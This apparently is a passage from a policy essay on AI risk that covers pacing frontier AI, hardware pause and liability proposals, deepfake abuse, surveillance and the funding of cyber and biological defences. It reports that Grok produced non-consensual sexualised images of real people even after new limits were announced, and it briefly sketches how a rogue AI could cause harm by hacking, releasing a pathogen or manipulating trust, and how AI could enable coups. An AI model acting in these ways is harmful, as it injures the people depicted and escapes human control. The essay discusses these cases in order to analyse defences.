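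The law would also make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve future ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day version, and that Amodei said the delay could grow. Anthropic also postponed training its next model by at least six weeks.

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait absurdly short. He supposes that AI is six generations away from a level at which Anthropic could no longer stop it. Waiting 14 days per generation would then add at most 84 days. The legal version, at 60 to 90 days per generation, would add 360 to 540 days, which is close to the year or two that Amodei wants. Both totals overstate the delay, because researchers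 can keep working with older models during the wait. The legal version matters much more, but Anthropic has not offered to wait that long unless its competitors do.

Others object to who would set the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow, and asks whether the industry should police itself. Amodei's call for legislation partly answers that objection. China has called pacing a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. The plan gives China reason for suspicion, since it calls for Chinese cooperation while keeping American export controls in place. Without China's participation, though, a long slowdown would mostly give Chinese developers time to catch up.

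### Buterin's liability and hardware pause

Buterin proposed liability first because it doesn't depend on guessing what the next generation of AI will look like. He would start with users, because they decide what the AI does. He expects this to favour tools that follow a person's instructions over systems that run by themselves. Many users could not pay for the damage from a catastrophe, so he would also make the companies that develop and host AI liable.

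More unusually, he would extend liability to the owners of any equipment that an AI takes over and uses to cause catastrophic harm. This rule would give companies throughout the economy a financial reason to improve their defences, for example by patching their servers.

Liability is weakest for the largest disasters. A company worth $100 billion can lose only a tenth of the cost of a $1 trillion disaster, so it has too little reason to be careful. Buterin concedes that lawsuits can't restrain armies, which he considers the most likely cause of a superintelligence disaster. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Amodei that liability is necessary but can't ensure safety by itself.

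If liability were not enough, Buterin would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for one or two years. Every industrial AI chip, but no consumer device, would contain a component that stops the chip unless it receives three signatures each week. Each signature would come from a different international body, at least one without military ties. The same signatures would work for every chip, so no government could keep its own data centres running while it shut down everyone else's.

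Suppose the world's stock of AI computing power triples every year. A 90% cut would return it to its level about two years earlier, and a 99% cut to its level about four years earlier. Researchers would keep their improved algorithms, so AI capabilities would be set back less than computing power.

The main obstacle is that the countries that make advanced chips would have to agree before the emergency, and data centres are already full of chips without the component. The switch would also concentrate power, because any one of the three bodies could stop most of the world's AI, including the AI that defenders use to repair software, by withholding its signature. The proposal is surprising from a critic of chokepoints, although Buterin intends it only as a stopgap.

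Defensive technology could help even against a rogue AI, because the AI would still have to act on the world to cause harm. Buterin lists hacking computers, releasing a pathogen, and persuading people to trust it or to distrust each other as possible routes. Secure software and clean indoor air would help whether the attacker was a person or a machine. This is a good reason to build these defences early, but they would have to hold against a system that might be better at finding gaps in them than the people who maintain them.

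### Sexual images made without consent

A fake sexual image of a real person harms them when someone makes or shares it, and colleagues or classmates who have seen it can't be made to forget it. Labelling the image "AI-generated" is therefore almost no help.

The tools are already widespread. Bernardi and colleagues noted in 2024 that open-weight models had been a source of such images. In *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt counted almost 35,000 downloadable model variants for imitating particular people, 96% of them women. Users had downloaded the variants nearly 15 million times. Making a variant can take as few as 20 photographs and 15 minutes on a good home computer.

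Even so, limits on mainstream tools matter, as Grok showed. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group didn't examine users' requests, so it couldn't say how many of the images showed real people who had not consented. Open models had been able to make such images for years, but Grok made this available to everyone on X and let them publish the results immediately.

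xAI announced new limits in January under pressure from several governments. Reuters reporters then asked the Grok chatbot for sexualised images of themselves and colleagues, often telling it that the person had not consented. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests in the first round and 29 of 43 in a second round later that month. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused the same or nearly identical requests, so developers can evidently prevent most casual abuse of their own products if they try.

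Authorities and companies have also acted against services built for this purpose. Closing one removes a convenient supply, at least until users find another. San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 popular "nudify" websites in 2024, and by mid-2025 ten of the sites had gone offline or blocked Californians. MrDeepfakes, the best-known site for sharing fake pornography, closed in May 2025 after a supplier withdrew its service. That month, payment companies pressed Civitai, a site for sharing image models, into banning models of real people. By July, the news site 404 Media had found more than 5,000 of the banned models on Hugging Face.

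The law increasingly covers making the images as well as sharing them. Since February 2026 it has been a crime in England and Wales to create a sexual image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one. The European law that delayed parts of the AI Act also added a ban on AI systems that make such images, which applies from 2 December 2026.

Takedown laws limit how far an image spreads. An experiment by Qiwei and colleagues (2024) suggests why a legal duty helps. They posted 50 AI-generated nude images on X, then reported half as copyright violations and half as non-consensual nudity. X removed all 25 images reported for copyright within 25 hours, but none of those reported for nudity in three weeks. American copyright law gave X a strong reason to act on the copyright reports, whereas only X's own policy covered the nudity reports at the time.

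The American Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Since May 2026 it has also required platforms to remove these images within 48 hours of a valid request and to look for identical copies. Civil liberties groups warn that people could use the procedure to suppress lawful material, because the law gives the person who posted an image no way to contest a false report. A picture can also reach everyone in a school group chat within minutes, long before the deadline.

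Image matching can block copies without a new report for each one. A victim can use StopNCII, a free service run by a British charity, to compute a fingerprint of the picture on their own phone. The picture never leaves the phone, but participating platforms receive the fingerprint and look for matches. Unlike the hashes in Content Credentials, this kind of fingerprint changes little when someone resizes the picture. By August 2024 Microsoft had used StopNCII's fingerprints to act on almost 269,000 images in its Bing search engine, and Google said in September 2025 that it would start using them too.

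AI weakens this method because an abuser can keep making new pictures. If someone makes 50 fakes and the victim finds five, the platforms can recognise copies of those five but not the other 45. The victim also has to know the images exist. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child abuse material, found 3,440 AI-generated videos of such abuse in 2025, up from 13 the year before.

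Supporters of defence can fairly reply that no limit on AI companies will stop an abuser who runs an open model at home, while search engines and social networks can still keep most people from seeing the images the abuser makes. For many victims, an image that thousands of people see is far worse than one that stays on a single computer. Removing these images and detecting copies therefore prevents a lot of harm, but this work starts only after the victim has already been harmed.

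### Surveillance and concentrated power

Mass surveillance used to need an enormous staff. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 90,000 employees and even more informants in a country of 16 million. A government that wanted to monitor ten minutes of phone calls a day from each of 10 million people would have about 1.7 million hours of talk to get through daily. Listening to it all would take more than 200,000 people working eight hours each. If AI could transcribe and summarise an hour of talk for ten cents, the job would cost about $170,000 a day.

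AI could weaken another old protection, rulers' need for people to carry out their orders. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, warns that a leader who can replace soldiers and officials with AI no longer has to worry that they will refuse. The head of an AI company could gain similar power if no one else had models as strong.

Defence is less effective against abuse by governments and AI developers because they control much of it. A government commands the police and can order companies to weaken their products. A developer sees what its customers ask and decides who gets its best models. Some defences against criminals also make this kind of abuse easier. Identity checks on AI customers and records of DNA orders give the authorities more information about people, though air filters and masks do not.

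Legal limits can work when courts and the press are independent. The US National Security Agency secretly collected the phone records of most Americans. After Edward Snowden revealed the programme in 2013, a court ruled it unlawful and Congress ended it. The EU's AI Act now bans companies and police forces from building facial recognition databases by scraping pictures indiscriminately from the internet. But the Act exempts national security, and secrecy makes any such limit hard to enforce. The American programme ran for more than a decade before the public learned of it.

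Developers sometimes try to limit how governments use their models. Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The government told its agencies to stop using Anthropic's models and labelled the company a supply-chain risk, until a federal judge temporarily blocked these measures in March. OpenAI quickly signed its own agreement with the Pentagon, which it said contained similar limits. Citizens have no vote on a company's terms of service, and a government can usually find another supplier if one refuses.

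Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, expects American security agencies to gain more control over frontier AI through a series of reasonable responses to real dangers. *Locked Down* (Leicht, 2026) describes an executive order that lets the National Security Agency decide which models count as a security matter and gives the government access to them before anyone else. The arrangement is officially voluntary, but Leicht thinks that, after what happened to Fable 5, no sensible developer will release a frontier model without asking.

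Leicht doubts that anyone can stop this, so he proposes dividing the power. He wants civilian agencies to stay involved, Congress to pass a law soon, and outside evaluators to become skilled enough that intelligence agencies can't claim to be the only experts. He cites the PATRIOT Act, which Congress rushed through after the attacks of September 2001, as a warning against waiting for a crisis. He accepts that these measures would not stop a government determined to override them.

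Encryption doesn't rely on the government's restraint. Since WhatsApp turned on end-to-end encryption for a billion users in 2016, even the company has been unable to read their messages in transit. A spy agency can still hack one person's phone, but hacking everyone's is much harder. Encryption can't hide a face from a street camera, though, and it usually doesn't hide who is talking to whom. It also needs legal protection. In 2025 Apple withdrew its strongest encryption for online backups from British users after the government secretly ordered it to provide access.

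Decentralisation is aimed more at developers' power. Someone who runs an open-weight model at home doesn't have to show a company every question, and the company can't cut off access. In November 2026 Buterin applied this thinking to a plan defended by the blogger Scott Alexander, in which safety-minded companies race ahead, pause near the most dangerous point, and make their AI safe before others catch up. *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) objects that people on both sides of most conflicts think they are the good side, so a plan that relies on the good side winning works equally well for the bad side. According to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026), his alternative combines open models and widely distributed defences with cryptographic checks and international oversight.

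Open models offer much less protection against state surveillance, because a police force can download them too and already has the cameras and the power to arrest people. Open models also bring back the danger of misuse by criminals and terrorists.

Buterin's best argument for defence is that good defences would remove an excuse for holding on to power. Where attack is easy, someone can pose as the people's protector and never step down. Better defences could help in a democracy that might otherwise panic, but they would not restrain a ruler who is already powerful enough not to need an excuse.

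### Permanent limits and temporary ones

Limits on making sexual images of people without their consent should be permanent. Better detection will not undo the injury, and the limits barely affect honest users, who have no need to make such images. Some abusers will always get round the limits, but the Grok case suggests that many more people abuse an easy tool than would install a difficult one.

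Legal limits on surveillance and on the use of AI to seize power should also be permanent, because the temptation to break them will not go away and every new government inherits the systems the last one built. Encryption makes it harder to break these limits in secret, so the law should protect encryption.

Slowing frontier AI mainly gives people more time to prepare. Each ability gets cheaper to reproduce, so a pause becomes harder to enforce the longer it lasts. The delay is worthwhile if researchers use it to make control and alignment reliable, and if others use it to secure the systems a rogue AI might attack. If that work fails, governments would have to choose between harsher enforcement and accepting the danger, and none of these proposals solves that problem.

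Some narrower rules should outlast any pause. As long as companies test agents, they will need to contain them, much as laboratories have to contain live viruses. A requirement that a person approve any nuclear launch should also be permanent.

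## Who deploys and pays for defence?

Many defences against AI misuse are already on sale, but much of their benefit goes to people other than the buyer. Suppose a company can clean the air in its offices for $10,000 a year. Fewer sick days would save the company $4,000, and its workers' families and neighbours would avoid $20,000 worth of illness. The town would gain $14,000 overall, but the company would lose $6,000, so it doesn't clean the air.

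### Why people buy too little defence

Insecure software can harm people who neither bought nor sold it. In October 2016 attackers hijacked cameras and video recorders, many of which still had their factory passwords, and used them to flood a company called Dyn with traffic. Dyn helped browsers find websites, so many Americans could not reach Twitter, Netflix and other sites for hours. The manufacturers had already been paid for the cameras, and the owners had little reason to complain because the cameras still worked.

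Companies that hold other people's data also ignore part of the harm a breach does to society, even when their security is excellent, according to Murphy and Stone. Companies with poor security tend to raise their security budgets only after an attack. The paper cites a forecast that organisations would spend $213 billion on security in 2025, but spending is very uneven. Only 19% of British businesses had given their staff any cybersecurity training in the previous year.

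Buyers who do care about security usually can't judge it. Two cameras may look identical in a shop even if one manufacturer spent a year removing flaws and the other made no effort. Few customers will pay extra for a difference they can't see, so the careful manufacturer loses money. In 1970, the economist George Akerlof described the same problem in the market for used cars. Labels can help, and Singapore has rated the security of smart devices from one to four stars since 2020. But a label would have done less to prevent the attack on Dyn, because the people choosing the cameras were not the victims.

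### Best-shot and weakest-link defences

The economist Jack Hirshleifer (1983), in *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot*, showed that the right remedy depends on how people's separate efforts combine. He imagined a round island where each resident owns a slice of land and builds the dyke along its stretch of coast. The sea comes in over the lowest dyke, so the laziest resident sets the level of protection for everyone. This is a weakest-link good. If resident i builds a dyke of height xᵢ, then

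protection = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ).

Hirshleifer's other example was a ring of missile batteries that all fire at a single incoming missile. One hit saves everyone, so only the best battery matters. This is a best-shot good:

protection = max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ).

Finding a flaw in shared software, like inventing a vaccine, is close to a best-shot good. Suppose 1,000 companies use the same free program, and a $50,000 search would find a flaw that will otherwise cost each of them $1,000. The search is worth 20 times its price, but no company will pay for it alone, and each can hope that another will. Something like this happened to OpenSSL, free software that encrypted connections for a large share of the world's websites. It was receiving about $2,000 a year in donations when researchers found a disastrous flaw, Heartbleed, in 2014. Large technology companies then pledged almost $4 million over three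 years to OpenSSL and similar projects.

The sensible policy for a best-shot good such as a vaccine is to pay a few very capable teams and give everyone the result, rather than pay every hospital to design its own. Paying more than one team makes sense when success is uncertain. If two independent vaccine projects each have a 50% chance of success, there is a 75% chance that at least one will succeed.

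Installing fixes across a connected network is much closer to a weakest-link good. If nine hospitals have excellent security but a tenth has an old server with access to all their systems, an attacker can reach the other nine through it. Another $1 million for the nine would achieve very little, while a small grant to the tenth could protect them all. DNA screening works the same way, because an attacker needs only one supplier that doesn't screen.

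Hirshleifer was fairly optimistic about weakest-link goods. Nobody on the island can rely on a neighbour's higher dyke, so each resident has a reason to build as high as the others. But this works only if every resident can afford a dyke and would suffer in a flood. A struggling hospital may be unable to afford its defences, and a careless DNA supplier may not suffer from an attack, since the victims would mostly be strangers. Weakest-link goods therefore tend to need a minimum standard for everyone and money for those who can't meet it. Smallpox is an encouraging precedent. The virus could return from any country that still had it, so foreign donors paid about a third of the roughly $300 million cost of eradicating it, and the last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977.

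Most defences combine more than one type of public good. Each building that cleans its air adds a little protection, however bad the air is in the worst building. A software fix is a best-shot good until somebody has written it, after which protection depends on thousands of people installing it. Project Glasswing put most of its effort into finding flaws, which helps explain why so many of them remain unfixed.

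### Four ways to get defences deployed

Governments can require someone to provide a defence, make someone liable for the damage if it is missing, buy it themselves, or fund those who build it.

| Method | Who pays at first | Where it works best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Suppliers, who pass the cost on to customers | Weakest-link goods with few suppliers | Burdens small companies most; can go out of date |
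| Liability | Whoever a court holds responsible | Frequent, traceable harms | Victims must prove the cause; the defendant may be unable to pay |
| Public procurement | Taxpayers | Products that need a guaranteed customer | May leave out whatever the government doesn't buy |
| Direct funding | Taxpayers or donors | Best-shot goods; the poorest members of a network | Can stop when the funder changes priorities |

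One advantage of liability is that governments don't have to choose the right technology. A revised European directive treats software as a product, so people can claim compensation if a defect, including a missing security update, injures them or destroys their property or personal data. This applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. A hospital can't use the directive to recover its own losses, though a patient who is hurt may have a claim. Proving the cause will often be difficult, because a break-in usually involves several mistakes by different companies.

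Procurement lets a government pay for a result. In July 2020 the United States agreed to pay $1.95 billion for 100 million doses of Pfizer and BioNTech's vaccine, provided regulators authorised it. The companies carried the risk of failure but knew they would have a customer if they succeeded. A standing order for reusable respirators could similarly keep a factory open between pandemics.

Direct funding suits work that nobody can sell, but it is precarious. In April 2025 the American government's contract for running CVE, the catalogue of software flaws that defenders everywhere rely on, came within hours of lapsing before officials extended it.

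Curl and Rozenshtein argue in *Mapping AI Policy* (2026) that a policy works better the more precisely it identifies the actor best placed to prevent the harm. One factor they list is the "least-cost avoider", the party that can prevent the harm most cheaply. For a camera with a bad factory password, that is plainly the manufacturer, who can fix a million cameras with one design change. Otherwise, a million owners would each have to learn how to fix their own.

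### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union applied this reasoning in the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers most hardware and software that can connect to another device or a network, from baby monitors to operating systems. The law's duties take effect in stages.

| Date in the Act | What begins |
|---|---|
| 10 December 2024 | The Act comes into force |
| 11 June 2026 | Rules for the bodies that will assess the riskier products |
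| 11 September 2026 | Manufacturers must report flaws that attackers are exploiting, and severe security incidents |
| 11 December 2027 | All the other duties |

From December 2027, a manufacturer may not sell a product with known exploitable flaws. The product must have secure default settings, and the manufacturer must keep a list of its software components and give outsiders a way to report problems. The manufacturer must also provide free security updates for at least five years, unless the product is normally used for less time. Where practical, these updates must install automatically unless the owner opts out. Automatic updates matter most for the weakest link, because they protect owners who never think about security.

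A manufacturer that learns of an exploited flaw must send the authorities a first warning within 24 hours, a fuller report within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. While the European Parliament and member states were negotiating the Act, dozens of security specialists warned that this reporting duty would give governments a collection of unrepaired flaws, which spies could misuse or thieves could steal. The final text lets authorities delay passing on the most sensitive reports, which reduces the danger but does not remove it.

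Authorities can fine a company up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher, for breaking the main security rules, and can take its product off the market. But manufacturers will assess most products themselves. The European Commission estimated in 2022 that compliance would cost about €29 billion and that the Act could save companies €180 billion to €290 billion a year in damage from security incidents. The Commission was promoting its own proposal, and nobody can check the forecast yet, but even much smaller savings could justify the cost.

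The Act leaves out much of the most vulnerable equipment. Apart from the reporting duty, it doesn't apply to products sold before December 2027 unless someone substantially modifies them. Medical devices and cars come under separate laws. Volunteers who write free software outside any business are exempt, which is reasonable because a fine would only make them stop. The Act will gradually make new products more secure, as the immobiliser mandate did for cars, but it won't secure old hospital scanners or pay exhausted software maintainers.

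### What has the new money bought?

The largest pledge for resilience comes from the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. In October 2025 it committed a combined $25 billion to health research and "AI resilience". The foundation did not say how it would divide the money between the two. An Associated Press report in Newsday pointed out that it also did not say how quickly it would spend the money.

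Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that the foundation's assets were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, making it the largest charity in the United States. Nearly all of that was equity in OpenAI or rights to more of it. The foundation had begun the year with only about $14 million, and in 2025 it gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations.

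In 2026 the OpenAI Foundation said it expected to invest at least $1 billion within a year across health, jobs, resilience and community programmes. 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026) reports that by early December the foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months, of which it had paid out several hundred million. Even if every approved grant counted towards the $25 billion, committing the full sum at that rate, $1.5 billion a year, would take almost 17 years, whereas open-weight models catch up with the frontier in months.

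The share for resilience is smaller. Around the start of June, OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in resilience grants. The programme covers biology, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and AI's effects on young people. Only the first two are mainly defences in the world. The plans for them are good, and include protective equipment, cleaner indoor air, and security for organisations that can't afford their own. For comparison, the foundation had announced $100 million for health research in April, and it added more than $125 million for scientific datasets in September. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) justifies the money for datasets by arguing that no single institution has enough incentive or capacity to pay for something that benefits everyone, an argument that applies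 equally to defence.

In September 2026, OpenAI separately pledged $1 billion in subsidised access to its cybersecurity models, along with training, technical support and partnerships (OpenAI, *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*). American operators of essential services come first, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026). *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) reports that the British government is putting £100 million into a laboratory for AI and biosecurity, and that OpenAI and Anthropic are adding up to £200 million. The companies' share consists of credits and access to models, not cash.

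Credits are more useful to a laboratory that needs to run a lot of AI than to a water utility that mainly lacks staff time to install fixes, because credits can't pay a technician. They also cost the giver less than their face value if the price includes a profit, and they may turn the recipient into a long-term customer. The training and support in OpenAI's programme could therefore matter more than the discounts.

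The foundation also has a financial interest in how people respond to AI risk. Its wealth rises and falls with OpenAI's value, so a strict limit on frontier models could shrink the fund, while defensive spending would not. *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign website critical of the company, says that nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who joined in September, is one of the two who don't. These ties are a good reason not to let one donor decide which defences a country builds, though they don't make the grants less valuable to the people they protect.

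### Many institutions or a few companies?

Governments could fill the gaps, but most have done little. Resilience needs legislators to pass laws and provide money, agencies to cooperate, and somebody to warn hospitals and schools and help them prepare. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that the United States does this badly because over decades it has added too many procedures and too many points at which someone can block a decision. In 2025 CISA, the agency that helps American organisations with cybersecurity, lost about a third of its staff.

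Restricting AI companies is politically easier because a president can act alone and the burden falls on the companies that created the risk. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that placing the burden there is morally satisfying, but they still prefer to repair ordinary policymaking, since a country will also need it for the next dangerous technology.

Supporters of restriction can reply to this explanation that if the government can't coordinate a dozen agencies and thousands of hospitals, a strategy that depends on its doing so is less realistic than one that supervises a few AI companies. Suppose a resilience plan works only if six institutions all do their part, and each independently has an 80% chance of doing so. The plan's chance of working is 0.8^6, or about 26%, so a restriction with a 50% chance of success would be the better bet.

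But if each institution protects its own sixth of the population, the same plan will protect 80% of people on average. Kapoor and Narayanan have this kind of case in mind when they call nonproliferation brittle and praise resilience for spreading defences across society. They are right about air filters and backup generators, but their argument is weaker for weakest-link goods, where one incompetent institution can undo the work of the others.

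Governments can also choose defences that require less of them. The Cyber Resilience Act puts the work of security on manufacturers, so dentists' offices don't each have to become good at it. Restriction also takes competence, and the June 2026 directive on Anthropic's models ended up cutting off permitted users too. Supervising American companies does nothing about a model that a foreign company has already published.

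### Costs to liberty and competition

Defences often work by checking who people are or watching what they do. A DNA supplier keeps records of its customers, a bank studies payments, and security software may read every file on an employee's computer. Each can be justified separately, but together they create a detailed record of people who have done nothing wrong, and governments may later use it for other purposes.

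Buterin worries that the authority in charge of protection can itself become a danger. His examples include the World Health Organization's slowness to accept that COVID-19 spreads through the air. He would hold users liable first, partly because developers who fear lawsuits may demand identity documents, monitor customers or exclude whole regions.

Cryptography can reduce some of these privacy losses. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A biologist could prove that a recognised institution had approved her for restricted work without identifying herself. After an attack, though, investigators would want to know who she was. One compromise would be to encrypt names and require a court order to decrypt them, but then everyone would have to trust whoever holds the keys.

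Compliance is also harder for small companies. A €50,000 security assessment costs 5% of revenue for a company with €1 million in sales, but 0.005% for one with €1 billion. A mandate can therefore reduce the number of suppliers, which makes inspection easier but means that each failure can affect more customers. In July 2024, a faulty update from one security company, CrowdStrike, accidentally crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals.

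Privileged access can also be unfair. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes a programme that opened a biology model to vetted developers and American government partners in May 2026. Such a head start may help defenders, but a security company with early access can offer better products than a rival without it, and the AI company that chooses between them may compete with both. Foreign hospitals also need protection as much as American ones do. Published criteria, a deadline for decisions and a right of appeal to someone outside the company would make such programmes fairer. These safeguards would also delay access, which matters because the defenders' head start may last only a few months.

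### A rule that attackers don't have to obey

These costs make it hard to present defence as the alternative to rules. A defence mandate is itself a rule, enforced by inspectors and fines, and it can burden innocent companies. Kapoor and Narayanan call a government intervention more "extraordinary" the more it acts before any harm has occurred, restricts people who aren't directly responsible, or bypasses normal lawmaking. Compulsory DNA screening has the first two features to some degree, because suppliers must check orders in case a customer is planning a crime. Legislators can avoid the third by debating and passing an ordinary law, as they did with the Cyber Resilience Act.

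The difference is that the camera manufacturer has to comply, rather than the ransomware gang. The manufacturer controls whether a gang can get into a new camera by guessing its password, and the authorities know where to find the manufacturer because it wants to sell its cameras openly in Europe.

Some sellers will still cheat. An importer may ship cheap cameras with no security through an online marketplace, and attackers can hijack the ones that get through. But the importer stands to make only a few euros on each camera, so a fine or a seized shipment can make cheating unprofitable.
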